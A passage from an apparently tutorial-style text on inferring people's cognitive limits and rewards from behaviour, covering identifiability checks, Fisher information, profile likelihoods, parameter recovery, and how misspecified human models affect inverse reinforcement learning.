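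The researchers infer $\theta$ while the agent is still acting. For each candidate value, the program simulates many versions of what the agent may still remember, then gives more weight to the candidates that make the next observed action probable. Averaged over eleven values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, the error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78, and was 0.009 after 100 steps. In one example with a true value of 0.4, the program could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for a time because both lead to similar actions.

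A simulated assistant used these estimates to decide how to help. It mostly left agents alone if they had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told those with $\theta$ of 0.9 or more where to go.

The inference is this accurate partly because the program knows the maze, the reward and how memories fade. Without that knowledge, a guess without looking could be explained by impatience. If the delay from looking outweighs half the value of a correct arrival, even someone with perfect memory should guess, since a guess is right half the time. Going back to check is much better evidence of forgetting. It takes time, so impatience can't explain it, and a person who remembers the object has no reason to go back unless they like the room.

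### Recording what people look at

An experimenter can observe planning more directly by hiding the rewards until the person asks to see them. In the Mouselab task, the person chooses a path through a branching tree and can first click on points in the tree to reveal their rewards. If Petra never clicks on the far points, the experimenter knows that she didn't see the large prize.

In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) use simulated agents to find which trees reveal the most about planning horizon and memory. The agents plan a limited number of steps ahead and remember only the last few values they uncovered. For each tree, the method calculates how much an agent's clicks and choices should reduce the observer's uncertainty about these limits. No single tree was best for every purpose,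 so the experimenter has to decide which limit matters most before choosing one.

The clicks alone do not separate a short planning horizon from discounting. In these trees each box contains −4, −2, 2 or 4, and each click costs 1. Suppose two paths both have an expected value of 0, and the person can open one box four steps along the first. If it contains 2 or 4 they take that path, and otherwise they take the other, so opening the box gains them 1.5 on average, which is more than the click costs. But for someone with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, that gain is worth only 0.98 now, so they leave the box closed, as would someone who can't plan four steps ahead. If clicks were free, the discounter would open the box, but the person with the short horizon would still have no use for it.

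## Checking whether the estimates can be trusted

A fitting program returns a number for every parameter, even one that the data hardly constrain. Researchers can run checks to decide which numbers to trust. The timed choice without a motor delay is simple enough for us to do most of these checks by hand.

### Sensitivity of the predictions

The sensitivity of a prediction to a parameter is how much the prediction changes when the parameter changes slightly. Sensitivities are easiest to compare when the parameters are on a logarithmic scale, because distances between log parameters measure relative errors, as *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) points out. A change of 0.01 in $\ln k$ is a change of about 1% in $k$, whatever its units.

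The model predicts a looking time of $t^* = \ln(k\rho/2)/k$ and an error rate of $E = 1/(k\rho)$, where $k$ is perceptual speed and $\rho$ is the number of seconds that a correct answer is worth. The sensitivities are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{k} - t^* & \tfrac{1}{k} \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are for $t^*$ and $\ln E$, and the columns are for $\ln k$ and $\ln\rho$. For Ella, with $k = 2$, $\rho = 5$ and a looking time of 0.805 seconds, a 1% increase in $k$ shortens the looking time by 3 milliseconds, and a 1% increase in $\rho$ lengthens it by 5 milliseconds. Either change lowers her error rate from 10% to about 9.9%.

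If the two columns were proportional, a change in ability could cancel a change in preference and leave both predictions the same. The determinant would then be zero. Here it is

$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{k} - t^*\right) + \tfrac{1}{k} = t^*,$$

so the changes never cancel exactly as long as the person looks at all. But the determinant shrinks with the looking time, so people who answer almost at once reveal little. Someone with $k = 2$ and $\rho = 1.1$ looks for 0.05 seconds and makes errors 45% of the time, much like anyone else who is nearly guessing.

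A researcher can do this check before collecting any data. It ignores measurement noise. It also covers only small changes around one set of parameter values, so it can miss a very different set that fits equally well.

### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix combines the sensitivities with the noise. If the measurement errors are independent and roughly normal, it is

$$F = J^\top \Sigma^{-1} J,$$

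where $\Sigma$ has the variances of the measurements on its diagonal. The inverse of $F$ gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimates.

If we know Ella's looking time exactly, the only noise is in her error rate. The standard error of $\ln E$ after $n$ trials is about $\sqrt{(1-E)/(nE)}$, which is 0.3 for 100 trials with 10% errors. Since $k = \ln(1/2E)/t$, the standard error of $k$ is $0.3/0.805 = 0.37$. With 1,000 trials it falls to 0.12. For the person who looks for only 0.05 seconds, 100 trials give a standard error of 2.3, which is larger than $k$ itself.

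Now suppose the clock adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds to each recorded time. For 100 trials,

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 243 & -370 \\ -370 & 636 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its inverse gives standard errors of 0.38 for $k$ and 0.58 for $\rho$. The noisy clock makes almost no difference to $k$, so buying a better one would be a waste of money. More trials would help, because they would measure the error rate better.

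If we already knew Ella's preference, the standard error of her capability $k$ would be $2/\sqrt{243} = 0.13$. Because we don't know her preference, the standard error is almost three times as large.

The matrix approximates the likelihood as a symmetrical bell curve, using only its curvature at one point. This approximation can be badly wrong in small samples. If Ella does only 20 trials, she has a 12% chance of making no errors, in which case the best estimate of $k$ is infinite and there is no curvature to measure.

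### Profile likelihoods

To compute a profile likelihood, the researcher fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and records the log-likelihood of the best fit. The 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This method does not assume that the likelihood is bell-shaped.

If Ella makes 10 errors in 100 trials and we know her looking time exactly, the interval for $k$ runs from 1.35 to 2.83. The Fisher matrix gives 1.27 to 2.73, so the approximation is good here. If she makes no errors in 20 trials, the profile rises and then levels off, so the interval includes every $k$ above 2.1.

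A completely flat profile indicates that the parameter is structurally non-identifiable (*Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, 2025). Ella's profile for $k$ is flat from 1.6 upwards if we do not know her motor delay.

*Parameter Identifiability of RNA Dynamics in PDE Transport Models* (2025) applies the method to simulated microscope data. Two of the four parameters had sharply peaked profiles, and the other two had flat ones. The researchers then fixed the two parameters with peaked profiles at every combination of values on a grid and found a single clear peak, so the data determined them jointly.

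*Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) recommends profiles as a compromise. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty more accurately but usually need many more simulations. Even a profile takes a lot of computation for some models in this field, since each refit may involve training new policies.

A profile's interval comes out too narrow if a refit fails to find the best values of the other parameters, because the fit then looks worse than it should. The threshold of 1.92 also assumes a large sample, so the interval can be misleading when there are few trials. For example, after 20 trials without an error, it excludes Ella's real $k$ of 2, although she would produce such a record about one time in eight.

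### Correlations and limits

A posterior distribution shows which parameters compensate for each other. With the noisy clock and 100 trials, the errors in $\ln k$ and $\ln\rho$ have a correlation of 0.94, so if we overestimate Ella's eyesight, we almost certainly also overestimate how much she cares about being right.

This matters when researchers compare people. Suppose 50 people are exactly like Ella, and a researcher fits the model to each one separately. The estimates of ability and preference will correlate at about 0.94 across the group. The researcher could easily conclude that people with better eyesight care more about accuracy, even though the correlation comes entirely from estimation error.

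Two parameters can depend on each other even when their correlation is near zero. For example, someone with $k = 2$ and $\rho = 2.72$ looks for 0.5 seconds. The same looking time would require $\rho = 3.3$ if $k$ were 1, and $\rho = 3.7$ if $k$ were 4. The relationship is U-shaped, so the correlation near the true values is zero even though $k$ completely determines $\rho$. A scatter plot of the posterior would show the curve. A narrow prior can also hide a relationship, by preventing either parameter from varying.

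The researcher should also look for estimates at the edge of the search range, like several of the reward weights in the point-and-click study. A limit on one parameter can also distort the estimates of others. If the search caps $k$ at 1.5 and matches Ella's looking time exactly, it returns $\rho = 4.5$ instead of 5, and 4.5 does not look suspicious. Widening the range and refitting shows whether the estimate settles inside the range or moves to the new edge. But an estimate in the middle of its range may be there only because the prior favours the middle.

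### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery tests the whole fitting procedure. The researcher simulates agents with known parameters, using as many trials as the real experiment, then fits the model to their behaviour and compares the estimates with the true values. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) distinguishes this from *model recovery*, which checks whether the model structure that generated the data explains them better than simpler or more complex alternatives.

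The same paper describes a problem called label switching. In a model where a person alternates between two sets of preferences, A and B, swapping the labels does not change the likelihood. Recovery can then look very poor because the fitted labels are swapped, so the researcher needs a rule for ordering them.

Recovery can fail even when the researcher has the right kind of model. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, simulated people who each made 200 choices among four options whose rewards drifted. Each person scored the options by combining what they had learned about the rewards with a tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much the learned rewards counted. The person took the option with the highest score 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

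For each of seven weights, Xie fitted the correct model to 150 choices from each of 250 people, with the noise level known. Depending on the weight, between 85% and 97% of people had several combinations of parameters exactly tied for the best fit. Ties are common because the predictions depend only on which option scores highest, and a small change in the weight or the learning rate often doesn't change that.

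This matters more when the true weight is low. When it was 0.1, the weights that fitted almost as well as the best one spanned 0.44 on average, nearly half of the possible range. When it was 0.5 or more, their span was only 0.07 to 0.08. A recovery test at a weight of 0.7 would therefore give false confidence in the estimates for people whose true weight is 0.1.

Group averages can hide errors in individual estimates. If half of the people with a true weight of 0.3 get an estimate of 0.1 and the other half get 0.5, the average is correct even though every individual estimate is off by 0.2.

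A small test of model recovery had a similar result. A standard selection criterion often treated a weak influence as no influence. Simulated people chose squares on a grid, guided partly by rewards and partly by a preference for nearby squares. When rewards had a weight of 0.1, the criterion chose a model with no role for rewards for six people out of ten. When the weight was 0.9, it chose a model with no preference for nearby squares for eight out of ten.

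Good recovery shows only that the data would determine the parameters if the model were right. A model that assumes people always try their hardest would pass a recovery test for perceptual speed on data simulated under that assumption, but it would still estimate Jonas's ability at half its real value because he works at half effort. In the pointing study, perceptual noise was easy to recover in simulation, but the estimates for real people matched their results on separate tests poorly.

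### Predicting a new condition

Researchers can detect a wrong model by using it to predict behaviour in a condition that was not used to fit it. Whether this works depends heavily on the condition they choose. For example, a deadline would expose the mistake about Jonas, but doubling the payoff for accuracy would not.

Predicting new trials of the same kind is a much weaker test, as Xie found with predictors that included a fine-tuned Llama language model. The test kept each simulated person's past choices but replaced their past rewards with somebody else's. In the version of the four-option task where scores depended only on learned rewards, the typical probability that each predictor gave to the actual choice was:

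| | Real rewards | Replaced rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The process that made the choices | 70% | 9% |
| Llama | 68% | 56% |

Llama was almost as accurate as the true process on the real records but responded far too little when the rewards changed. It could be accurate without responding much to rewards because past choices reveal a lot about which options recently gave high rewards. A version trained without any rewards still reached 62% accuracy. Someone who used Llama as a model of the people would conclude that they hardly cared about rewards.

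A simple reinforcement-learning model predicted the real records less well, at 57%, but its probabilities changed more like the true ones when the rewards changed. Llama did better on both measures in the grid task, so this result is not a general argument for simple models.

Success in one new condition does not guarantee success in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, and the AI knows exactly how each affects both the disease and blood pressure. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two causal models fit everything observed so far:

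| | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| One possible model | 20% | 80% |
| Another possible model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will keep choosing B if it relies on the model in the top row and switch to A if it relies on the other. An observer cannot tell from its past behaviour which it will do, even though its goal and competence are known. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the observer can still rule out one of the treatments. Roughly, the observer is more likely to be able to do so when the new situation was common in the observed data.

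The observer can prepare for new conditions by choosing which conditions to observe. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms that select the dynamics for each demonstration, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need to learn a reward that transfers.

### Which modelling errors leave the reward usable

No model of a person is exactly right, so the observer needs to know which errors matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the fitted functions are not flexible enough to represent what they should, from behavioural misspecification, where the agent does not make decisions as the model assumes. With behavioural misspecification, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's.

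Skalse and Abate work out when the inferred reward is still good enough, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does. The table gives their results for an observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

| What the observer gets wrong | Same best policies? | Same ranking? |
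|---|---|---|
| The inverse temperature | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, though the best action is still the most common | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The dynamics | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

If a single inverse temperature applies to the whole task, getting it wrong only rescales the estimated reward and leaves every ranking unchanged. The scale still matters for predicting how a person would respond to a bonus.

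An observer who assumes the wrong pattern of mistakes can infer the wrong reward. Suppose three plans are worth 10, 9 and 0 to someone who picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The observer correctly identifies the best plan but concludes that the other two are equally good, because they are chosen equally often. A machine that used this reward would do well until the best plan became unavailable, and would then have no reason to prefer the plan worth 9 to the one worth 0.

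The other standard models tolerate less error. An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal has no protection against any error, except in trivial tasks. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), an earlier summary of this work, places the maximal causal entropy model between the optimal and Boltzmann-rational models in tolerance.

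The results for the discount factor and the dynamics hold however small the error is. Potential shaping shows why. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer treats two rewards as interchangeable if they differ by $0.91\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. For the person, only $0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ cancels out, and the remaining $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ is a real reward for reaching $s'$. If $\Phi(s')$ is 1,000, that reward is 10.

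A small error about the dynamics has a similar effect. If the observer thinks a person hits a target 80% of the time, a click is worth 0.8 whether the person values a hit at 1 and a miss at 0, or a hit at −99 and a miss at 400. If the real hit rate is 79%, the click is worth 0.79 under the first pair of values and 5.79 under the second.

These examples need strange or enormous rewards, so a short list of sensible features with moderate weights may again give some protection.

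Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Someone who prefers one of two actions by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time. If a habit moves this to 49.75%, the observer infers the opposite preference. Their proof relies on agents who are nearly indifferent to everything, so they suggest requiring the reward to have some minimum size.

### A more hopeful result

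Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by making stronger assumptions. They first show that, in a task with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their construction is artificial, because it changes the probabilities of exactly those actions that are in the record.

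They then assume that the reward weights are identifiable and that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in those weights. Roughly, this means that if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{(gap between assumed and real behaviour)}.$$

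The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states that the person visits. It is zero if both give every action the same probability. The constant $c$ is the least curvature of the log-probabilities as the weights change. With a gap of 0.02, the bound is 0.04 if $c = 1$ but 4 if $c = 0.01$. When the log-probabilities curve little in some direction, the estimates are therefore less precise and modelling errors can distort them more.

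Hong and colleagues also bound the gap when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, but the bound is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it allows a gap of up to 8.9. Even assuming the person acts completely at random would give a gap of at most 1.39.

Their experiments are more reassuring than this number. They simulated people who overestimated their control, were short-sighted or were still learning, and in each case small gaps between assumed and actual behaviour came with small errors in the inferred reward. They then trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander and moved the assumed model towards that policy in stages. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model got closer, with no sign that a small modelling error could make it large. But each experiment estimated only one number, such as the position of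 the landing pad. With one unknown, no other parameter can compensate for an error, so these tests do not cover trade-offs between ability and preference.

### When irrationality helps

The optimistic agent beside the dangerous hole revealed more about its reward than a rational one would have. In the same paper, *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan looked for this effect in a simulated driver merging into traffic. The driver could have any of four rewards, which differed in the weight placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

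| Planning horizon | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

With four possible rewards, 25% is what an observer would get by guessing. The far-sighted drivers drove better and revealed almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in small random tasks. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, noisy choice and several forms of short-sightedness. With enough data and the right degree of irrationality, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

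These gains disappear if the observer's model of the person is wrong. When the observer assumed that a systematically irrational person was Boltzmann-rational, inference could be worse than no inference. An observer with a bad model may become confident in a false reward and give the true one a probability near zero, lower than the 25% it would get if the observer ignored the driver's behaviour.

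Observers who assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did observers who mistook a short planning horizon for heavy discounting, or the reverse. An observer who confuses Oscar's impatience with Petra's short horizon may therefore infer which prizes they want in a maze more accurately than one who ignores both. The confusion would still lead to the wrong help, because only Petra benefits from hearing about the distant prize.

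### Agents that learn while they are observed

Most of these methods assume that the person's abilities stay the same throughout the record. Suppose Ella is new to the timed choice, and practice raises her perceptual speed from 1 in the first half of the session to 3 in the second, while $\rho$ stays at 5. Her error rate falls from 20% to 6.7% and her looking time from 0.92 to 0.67 seconds. Fitting the model to her overall averages gives $k = 1.66$ and $\rho = 4.5$, so part of her improvement appears as a weaker preference for accuracy.

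Fitting the two halves separately solves the problem here. It gives the correct speeds and $\rho = 5$ in both halves, whereas growing boredom would have lowered $\rho$ and left $k$ unchanged. Each fit uses only half of the trials, which increases the standard errors by about 40%.

People also learn what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from choices alone in such cases, for example when the user of a film recommender is still discovering which genres they enjoy.

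In one version, the learner is Boltzmann-rational according to its current estimate of the rewards, and this estimate approaches the truth. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option and converts the frequencies into rewards with the Boltzmann formula. This can make the observer mistake early ignorance for a weak preference. Suppose a user's reward is 1 higher for thrillers than for comedies, with $\beta = 1$, but the user chooses both equally often for the first 500 films before settling at 73% thrillers. The observer estimates the difference in reward as 0.47 after 1,000 films and 0.94 after 10,000.

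Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the total error of this method. If the learner's total error grows in proportion to the square root of time, so does the observer's, up to a logarithmic factor, and the average error therefore goes to zero. The bound is looser if the learner rarely chooses some options, and the observer must know $\beta$.

An observer who knows only that the learner has no regret in the long run can infer much less. No regret means that the learner's average loss compared with always choosing the best option approaches zero. A learner that picks the same option every time meets this definition whether that option is worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the options are worth the same. The observer can work out which option the learner prefers by assuming that its latest choice is the best one, but has no general way to work out how much better that option is than the others.

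With a more detailed model of learning, an observer can again estimate the size of the preference. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study learners who keep trying each option until the evidence shows that it is worse than another. These learners take longer to reject a slightly worse option than a much worse one, so the time at which they give up on an option indicates how much worse it is. The paper proves that an observer who knows the learner's rule can recover the reward of every option, up to a constant, from one long record of choices, without seeing what the learner earned. The error for an option cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it, so precise estimates require enough exploration.

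The rule matters because some good learners reveal nothing about these differences. A learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then sticks with the best also has no regret in the long run, but how often they try an inferior option doesn't depend on how bad it is. Guo and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a known rule when the learner is a standard algorithm running an experiment. When the learner is a person, the rule is unknown and has to be estimated along with their other limits.

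Both papers also assume that the rewards themselves do not change. A user who stops watching horror films after a month may have found out that they never liked them, or may have liked them and grown tired of them.
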